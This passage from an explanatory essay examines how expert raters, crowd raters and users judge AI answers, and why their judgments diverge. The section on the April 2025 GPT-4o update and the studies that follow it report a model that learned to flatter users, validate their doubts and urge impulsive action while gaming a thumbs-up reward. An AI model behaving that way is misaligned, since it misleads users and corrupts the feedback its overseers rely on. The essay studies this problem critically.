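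The graders' written reasons help separate these qualities, which a bare choice between two answers would mix together. GDPval's experts explained each choice, so the researchers could sort the explanations by type. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude most often lost because it did not follow the instructions. A developer can train against those two faults separately, or ignore one.

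Expert grading is expensive. Three experts graded each of three attempts per task, so each model required 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of professional time. OpenAI offers the automated grader as a cheaper option but does not consider it a full substitute.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Developers would especially like expert ratings in mental health, because a bad answer can lead to someone's death. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a detailed written description of every score. They had first spent 90 minutes together practicing and discussing where they differed.

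The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which splits the variation in scores by where it comes from:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + remaining variation)

An ICC of 1 means that the scores differ only because the answers do. If one rater is always a point stricter than another, the ICC falls, even though both put the answers in the same order. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists' ICC was 0.295 for active listening, their best result, and 0.204 for correctness. For "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" (how clearly the model states its limits), it was 0.087, so less than a tenth of the variation in those scores came from differences between the answers.

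The psychiatrists also agreed less on some of the most serious subjects. A psychiatrist's score differed from the average of the three by about 0.60 points for answers about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Interviews afterwards explained much of the disagreement. One psychiatrist wanted the model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Hardly any answers included this reminder, so the psychiatrist gave 92% of all the answers a 2 for boundaries. Another was satisfied if an answer wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help, and scored the same answers from 3 to 5. The third cared most about whether a person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. The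 psychiatrists disagreed about how a chatbot should behave, and more training in psychiatry would not settle that disagreement.

But that doesn't explain why the psychiatrists also disagreed about correctness, which the study defined as conformity with clinical evidence. Here Shanteau's conditions are more helpful, because the task met none of them well:

- **Feedback.** A psychiatrist who rates a single message never learns what its reader did next. Even with real patients, the consequences may take months to appear, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.
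- **A verifiable standard.** Psychiatry has guidelines for treating patients over time, but none for scoring one reply to a stranger. The same reply may help one person and harm another.
- **Separate parts.** The form listed eight qualities, but the psychiatrists did not always judge them separately. Their scores for how severe a harm could be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that both came from one overall impression of risk.

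Averaging more psychiatrists' scores would give a more reliable result. For k raters, the reliability of the average is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so averaging three raters gives only about 0.22 on boundaries. Reaching 0.60, which counts as good, would take 16 raters. But the average would be a compromise between different standards, and Jafari and colleagues object that it might not match any clinician's judgment.

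The psychiatrists' disagreement may look worse in these numbers than it would in RLHF, though. Jafari and colleagues stress that when the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the strict one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But the strict one gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so this mostly shows that the two used different parts of the scale, rather than that they ranked the answers in opposite orders. A constant gap between raters would cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula, but a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 still expresses few preferences to learn from. The study also had only three psychiatrists, each with a distinct approach, so another three might have agreed more or less.

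### Judging an answer one could not have written

So far, the experts could have done the work themselves at least roughly as well as the model. That is changing, and it's less clear how informative an expert's judgment is once the model's answer is better than anything the expert would have written.

Some evidence comes from HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026. It is a collection of conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, each with a rubric listing what a good response should and should not contain. According to the benchmark's abstract, reproduced on Wizwand, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the same questions. They worked within their own specialties, with web access and as much time as they liked, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI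 tool for physicians*.

The physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians. OpenAI built the test and its product scored highest, but the company had deliberately favored conversations that were difficult for its own recent models, which should have put those models at a disadvantage.

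A model's answers scored higher than physicians' answers on rubrics that physicians wrote. This is possible because listing what an answer needs is easier than remembering all of it while writing one. A doctor might forget to mention a drug interaction but agree that it belongs in the rubric. The rubrics also pool the knowledge of several physicians, while each physician's answer draws on the knowledge of one.

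The gap may partly reflect things other than medical skill. A doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and may lose points for it. Long answers can also have an advantage in automated grading, so the official score is corrected for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. A doctor may also lose points for a defensible disagreement with the rubric.

A rubric is also limited by what the people who wrote it know. If none of the physicians knew about a rare side effect, no item gives credit for mentioning it, and if all of them believed something false, a model that knew better would lose points. A score of 59 is still well below that limit, but a rubric will be less useful for telling apart two models that both know more than its writers.

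Rubrics leave out some expert judgment. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on grading AI-written clinical notes, 20 clinicians wrote 3,108 rubrics, each taking about 18 minutes and costing about $29.50. The clinicians were confident that the rubrics captured what belongs in a good note, but they found it especially hard to write criteria for patients' emotional content, treatment plans, and who had said what.

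Rubrics at least state what the experts were looking for, unlike plain approval. Before releasing its product, OpenAI had doctors test 6,924 conversations in their everyday work, and the doctors rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That figure, like any approval rate, is hard to interpret without knowing how many unsafe responses the doctors would have caught.

The research group Epoch AI has graded models on work its staff can still do better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's ordinary work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and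 none met the employee standard on any task.

When Epoch's staff graded models' work by hand, they found a difference that automated tests had missed. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own tasks. The staff knew what the work was for and could notice when a model relied on its first attempt or missed the key finding. The models were worse judges, and rated their own output above better human work. Epoch's staff also have some authority over the standard, since Epoch decides what work it accepts. But their grades show what experts can notice while they are still ahead of the model, and Fable's rapid improvement suggests that this lead may not last.

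Programming lies somewhere in between, because experts can run the code. The company Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a change, a judgment programmers regularly make. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any of them scores zero. The team reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark.

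Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger tasks and stricter criteria, many of which concern things a request leaves unsaid, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the program when the user mentioned only one instance. The gap between the best and worst of eight models grew from 11 points on the previous version to 28 on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%. The larger tasks probably account for some of the spread, but a test that ordinary solutions no longer pass also gives better evidence of which model is better.

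Maintainers decide what goes into their projects, but their approval doesn't guarantee that the code works. When Cognition's people and automated tools re-examined changes that maintainers had already accepted, they often found subtle flaws. In one case an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project after a person had confirmed it. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the maintainer originally merged, though not necessarily because of a flaw each time. Experts doing everyday review had approved some flawed changes, and the same kind of expert did better with more time, explicit criteria and a machine to search for problems.

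A person who could not have written the better answer can often still judge it if they can break the judgment into smaller checks that they are able to make. This is harder when an answer draws on several fields and no one person knows them all.

### Ruling out a wrong answer

A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge, even if nobody can supply the right answers.

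Their method needs questions with a fixed list of options, exactly one of them correct, and a specialist for each option. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes gives them the correct answer, while a no only rules out that option. With four options, about three quarters of the questions get a no.

Suppose a specialist has ruled out one wrong option on each of 1,000 four-option questions, and a model answers 700 of them correctly. On those 700, the model never picks the ruled-out option. On the other 300, it picks one of three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so the model picks the ruled-out option about 100 times.

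The same reasoning works backwards. Let A be the model's accuracy, which nobody knows, and q the share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option, which anyone can count. The model is wrong with probability 1 − A, and a wrong pick matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), so

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With K = 4 and q = 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, or 70%. Counting every answer that no specialist ruled out as correct would have given 90%, because those answers included 200 of the model's 300 mistakes.

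The method needs more questions when the answers are only partly known. To be as precise as n questions with known answers, it needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) questions with one option ruled out, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy and four options, that is about 386 questions instead of 100.

The formula depends on two assumptions about the specialists: that they never rule out the correct answer, and that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one they rule out. Small departures have large effects, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. Here is what would happen to the estimate for a model that is really 70% accurate:

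| Behavior of the specialists | q | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 10% | 70% |
| 5% of the options they rule out are correct | 13% | 61% |
| They rule out options that the model picks half as often | 5% | 85% |

The last row is more worrying because it makes the model look better than it is. This could easily happen if specialists chose which option to reject, because they would tend to choose the most obviously wrong one, which a capable model seldom picks. Yin and colleagues prevent this by assigning the specialists at random. But a specialist who must answer yes or no may guess on a hard case, which could violate the assumption in the second row.

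Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, among others. They also used the estimate in place of true accuracy to choose between AI agent designs, and the agents improved. But the estimate describes a whole set of answers and doesn't identify which of the surviving answers are right.

Nobody can list every possible answer to a request for a proof or a business plan, so the formula doesn't apply to most of what people ask of chatbots. A tax lawyer can still reject a business plan for its illegal tax scheme without knowing whether the factory it describes would work. If the lawyer, an engineer and an accountant all find no fault with the plan, that is weaker evidence than such a rejection, because the plan may fail at a point that each of them assumed another had checked.

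## What does it mean when raters disagree about which answer is better?

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed partly because each held the chatbot to a different standard, so neither side was making a mistake. Other disagreements happen because a rater made an error. A developer who sees only the raters' choices usually can't tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose four raters compare answers A and B, and two choose A and two choose B. Two of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a bug in A. The request may have been unclear, so the raters interpreted it differently. The raters may have different but stable preferences, with two preferring short answers and two preferring long ones. Or A and B may be so close in quality that everyone chose almost at random.

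The Bradley–Terry model would give A and B equal scores in all four cases, which is clearly right only for the coin tosses. If the split comes from mistakes, more ratings will help, provided that most raters are usually right and their mistakes are independent. If the request was unclear, more ratings will only measure how common each reading is. If people want different things, the split is already an accurate result, and it might be best for the AI model to give them different answers.

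Uneven splits can do more harm than even ones. If 60% of raters prefer short answers, a reward model can learn that proportion exactly and still give short answers the higher score. Training then pushes the model toward short answers for everyone, including the other 40%.

### Why raters disagreed in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets from 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each compared by four people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two were ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers inferred preferences from these scores and restored the most contested pairs, which the published version of HelpSteer2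 had left out.

They called a pair diverging if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had a strong preference, which excludes many close calls. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the usual threshold of 0.6. (This is a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.)

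The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
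| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited, and both are sensible readings of the request.

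Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than errors. That seems right for necklaces, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and they agreed only moderately on what those causes were (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The result is also difficult to apply to harder subjects. Two raters who cannot check a proof may judge by length instead, one choosing the thorough version and the other the concise one. Their disagreement would look like a matter of style even if one of the proofs was wrong.

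### What reward models and AI judges do with a split vote

Ordinary reward models barely distinguish a split vote from a clear win. On HelpSteer2, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two answers were 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie.

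The researchers instead propose a reward model that predicts a normal distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean and a variance. The difference between two answers' scores therefore also has a distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference.

Suppose answers A and B have the same mean score and their scores vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will call a tie. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie, 24% will strongly prefer A, and 24% will strongly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model would predict an even split in both cases, so it can't distinguish indifference from disagreement.

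On MultiPref, the new reward model predicted which answer a rater chose as well as a Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3%), and it was better at detecting disagreement between raters. Given one pair of answers that raters strongly disagreed about and one other pair, it would identify the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. Despite this improvement, it would still mislabel many pairs.

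AI judges have the same problem. With one widely used judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 76.0% of those on which they were strongly split. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have complied or refused, the judge favored the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but only 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer who taught a model to ask might see its score fall, even though many users would have wanted the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

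### How later datasets got higher agreement

Raters in later datasets appear to agree far more. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs. They recruited better-qualified raters, including people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code, but they also removed much of the disagreement before measuring it.

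An earlier dataset better shows how much this matters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people compare answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair, and dropping pairs where even those were more than two points apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Then dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

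If four people rate a pair −3, 1, 2 and 3, this procedure keeps the last three. The dataset then shows agreement that the second answer is better and omits the rating from the person who thought the first was much better. Dropping that rating may be sensible if the person misread the question, but the rating alone doesn't show that they did. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends that developers publish every rater's choice, so that others can study the disagreements and ties.

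Agreement also depends on which answers raters can choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers that reflected different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. After losing a relative, some people might want a religious answer and others a secular one. But when language models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained any that reflected traditional values. If all four answers are secular, raters cannot show that they disagree about religion.

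To solve this, the researchers asked a model for four answers that represent diverse values, which raised the figure from 15% to 60%. They used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, enough to show how opinion divides on a single prompt.

A forced choice can also make people appear to disagree when they would have been happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority approval. One example in the paper is the year Malaysia became independent, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

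Participants approved 65% of all the answers. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval, close to the 79% observed. So the 79% shows that picking a single winner discards many answers people would accept, but not that the discarded answers represent a distinct point of view.

### Training only on pairs that raters agree about

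If disagreement is mostly noise, removing it should produce a better reward model. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They note that in this dataset, agreement among researchers depended heavily on how different the summaries were, ranging from about 65% for the hardest comparisons to 80% for the easiest, with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to about 95% after the researchers discussed the comparisons, which suggests that many of the disagreements were oversights or misunderstandings.

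Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the spread best predicted people's choices on new pairs, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement set did worst. The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and expert ratings of news summaries, where 1 is a perfect match.

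| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

People tend to agree when one summary is much worse than the other, and a reward model can often learn to spot the worse one by its obvious faults. Gooding and Mansoor warn that training only on these pairs may teach the model to rely on superficial features. Their model trained on high-agreement pairs was weaker on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. When they used it to train a summarizer, two of three measures of overlap with reference summaries did not improve.

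But the same model was the best of the four on factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. The random set came first or second on every quality, so a developer who doesn't know which qualities matter most might do well to keep the mix of comparisons unchanged. However, this was a small study of one task, and harder comparisons may not help if the raters are guessing.

### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

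Another approach is to keep the disagreements but give more weight to better raters. The usual check compares a rater with an expert, but the expert may just have different preferences. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead propose checking whether raters make the same choice when they see the same pair of answers again. They model each choice as either careful or a coin toss. If a rater is careful with probability h each time, and always repeats a careful choice, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is (1 + h²)/2. A rater who repeats 82% of their choices would then be careful about 80% of the time. However, a rater who always chose the more confidently written answer, even when it was worse, would also be perfectly consistent.

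The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that compares raters with one another. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their verdicts with these guesses.
3. Guess the truth again, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

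For yes-or-no verdicts, a rater who is right with probability *a* gets a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), if both verdicts are equally likely to be true and both kinds of mistake are equally common. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

The method needs several verdicts on each item, and developers often pay for only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating reliability while they train a model on the labels. REALM gives each rater i a reliability β between 0 and 1, and for a question with K options assumes that

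P(rater i chooses y) = βᵢ × P(model predicts y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

The method assumes that a rater either follows the model's current prediction or guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and each rater's reliability, β, together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A rater whose labels fit the patterns in everyone else's gets a higher β and more influence.

On three datasets with real crowd labels of uneven quality, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons. When several raters judged whether each Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, REALM reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority vote. Training on correct labels reached 96.3%. The researchers had deliberately combined the best and worst raters, which suits REALM. On a fourth dataset, with raters of similar quality, REALM made no real difference. In simulations, it beat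 ordinary training in 152 of 162 settings.

REALM had trouble with a simulated task called PIQA, a test of physical common sense with only two options per question. It gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a reliability of just 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that two options make it hard to tell good raters from guessers, who are right half the time. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added bad raters to a single good one, to 65.2% with two bad raters, 54.3% with four and 43.6% with nine, which is worse than guessing.

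The bad raters' behavior suggests another reason for that fall. Each was right only 10% of the time, so with nine of them, 82% of all labels were wrong. Wrong labels all pick the same answer when a question has two options, but are spread over three answers when it has four. On a science test with four options and the same mix of raters, REALM still reached 53.2%, not far below the 59.6% from correct labels.

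### When most raters make the same mistake

Raters who are less skilled than the model also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose three ordinary raters and one specialist judge 100 answers, 60 of which are correct. The ordinary raters cannot check the content, so they approve whatever looks polished, while the specialist judges every answer correctly.

| Answers | Number | Three ordinary raters | Specialist |
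|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 30 | Approve | Approve |
| Wrong but polished | 20 | Approve | Reject |
| Correct but plain | 30 | Reject | Approve |
| Wrong and plain | 20 | Reject | Reject |

Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority verdict, which here is that polished answers are correct. The ordinary raters match this verdict on all 100 answers, so the method estimates that they are perfect. The specialist matches it on only 50, so the method estimates that the specialist does no better than chance and gives their ratings no weight. The next round then produces the same verdicts as the first, so the process stops. In reality, the ordinary raters were right on 50 answers and the specialist on all 100.

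Dawid–Skene assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Three independent raters would almost never make the same 50 mistakes, so the method rates it much more likely that the three are right. Something similar happened in the REALM simulations when two bad raters and one good one labeled every question. On the four-option science test, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, while a model trained on the raw labels scored 44.9%.

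REALM did better on that test, at 56.6%, probably because the model it was training had already learned some science and could give more weight to the good rater. That could also help with a skill gap, but raters would then be trusted for agreeing with a model, which is awkward if their job is to catch a model's mistakes.

Quality control can make the problem worse. The company that collected the ratings for *HelpSteer2* (2024) took several measures, including removing raters who consistently disagreed with the others, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. In the example above, removing such raters would exclude the specialist and raise kappa to 1. Testing raters on a few answers with known verdicts would be more useful. If the developer could establish the truth about ten of the 100 answers, chosen at random, the specialist would be right on all ten and the others on about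 five.

### When to average, keep the split or ask again

Averaging ratings works well when raters disagree because they make independent mistakes in judging the same thing. One sign of this is that raters change their minds when a colleague points out what they missed. Averaging also works for close calls, though letting raters declare a tie costs less. Some ratings are too inconsistent to be worth averaging. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

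If raters give the same answers on another day and still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the developer should keep their disagreement in the training data. A reward model that predicts the distribution of ratings can then flag requests on which no single answer will suit everyone, and the assistant can adapt to the user's preferences. Many answers to questions about values would not meet the first condition, because people would answer differently on another day.

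Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question may not reveal this difference, because the raters may each apply their own meaning consistently. The developer has to ask them what they meant, then replace the single question with one about information and another about support. If the user's request was unclear, rather than the rating question, the assistant can ask the user to clarify.

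When raters disagree about whether a proof is valid, someone still has to check the proof. An objection from one rater who can say which step fails is stronger evidence than any number of approvals from raters who could not follow the proof.

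## What can users report that a model cannot work out for itself?

Some user objections depend on facts that a model couldn't work out even if it were more skilled. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The model could have asked, but the user would still have had to supply the answer. By contrast, when a rater identifies the step where a proof fails, the model that wrote the proof could have found that step itself if it had been better at mathematics.

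A specific report, such as the request for a vegan recipe, identifies something the answer got wrong or left out. A general reaction, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, records only how much the user liked the result. A developer who saw only an honest thumbs-down for the pasta recipe could not have known whether the user objected to the bacon or to the writing.

Users often give specific feedback without being asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the model's previous answer. Praise was rare. Users mostly rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something that was missing.

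Hired raters usually can't give such reports, because they judge answers to someone else's question and have to guess what that person wanted. Users who rate answers to their own questions know what they wanted, but they are also the people an answer can flatter. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the prompt and rate the answer.

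### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a model on users' general reactions can contribute to sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards already used in training. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

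Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran offline tests in areas such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while it compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like the model, and probably did. But training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so more thumbs-up were hardly independent evidence of better answers.

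The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

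The testers' remark was also a general reaction, but it came from people who knew OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy. However, "slightly off" was too vague to check. If a tester had reported that the model praised an obviously bad plan, OpenAI could have given the model a hundred bad plans and counted how many it praised.

Lambert suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit, since training tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise. He notes that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also says the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test could have measured the average conversation accurately and still missed the harmful ones.

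OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised more ways for users to give direct feedback before a release. This feedback is more likely to help if users can explain what bothered them, because the A/B test had already collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Agreeable answers get better ratings

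Experiments confirm that people reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy above agreement, one version was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. They first tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong one. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the version without special instructions with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

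About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. In the policy discussions, people gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version. But the emails were about equally good whichever version had commented on them.

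Users also didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions. Their ratings therefore barely distinguished a model that kept most of its correct answers under pressure from one that gave up nearly all of them. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so participants never chose between a true answer and a false one. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the study cannot separate dislike of its tone from dislike of disagreement.

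Asking people for their reasons can help show what their preferences measure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Their answers are good evidence of how the conversation felt, but a developer who looked only at the choices might take them as evidence of good advice.

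### Correcting votes for style

Length and formatting also affect general preferences, and they are easier to measure than agreeableness. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula with measures of style:

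P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β(A) − β(B) + Σ γ(f) × Δ(f)))]

Here β is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer. Δ(f) is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. The weight γ(f) measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates each model's strength with the measured effects of style removed.

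With all the features included, a one-standard-deviation increase went with higher odds of winning by 11% for bold text, 8% for length, and 17% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are modest. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, one standard deviation more bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 52.6%. But a model that uses bold text in nearly every answer gets this advantage repeatedly, and many models are close in strength. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

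Correcting the ranking for style did not make it agree better with tests of ability, as we would expect if style only distorted the votes. Across the 38 models in both, the uncorrected ranking correlated at 0.717 with Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Correcting for formatting alone lowered this to 0.703, and correcting for everything lowered it to 0.635. Correcting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with six narrower benchmarks, although all seven differences from correcting for formatting were small enough to be due to chance.

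The correction may not help, because style is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. Bold text can help a reader find the main point, and a longer answer may be more complete. Suppose voters prefer answers with bold text because those answers are better organized. The formula gives bold text a positive weight, just as it would if voters simply liked how bold text looks, and the correction then removes a real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed could separate the two explanations. They recommend publishing both rankings.

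*MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between models, similarly adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. Adjusting for citations raises the same difficulty, since a citation can be decoration or can let a doctor check a claim.

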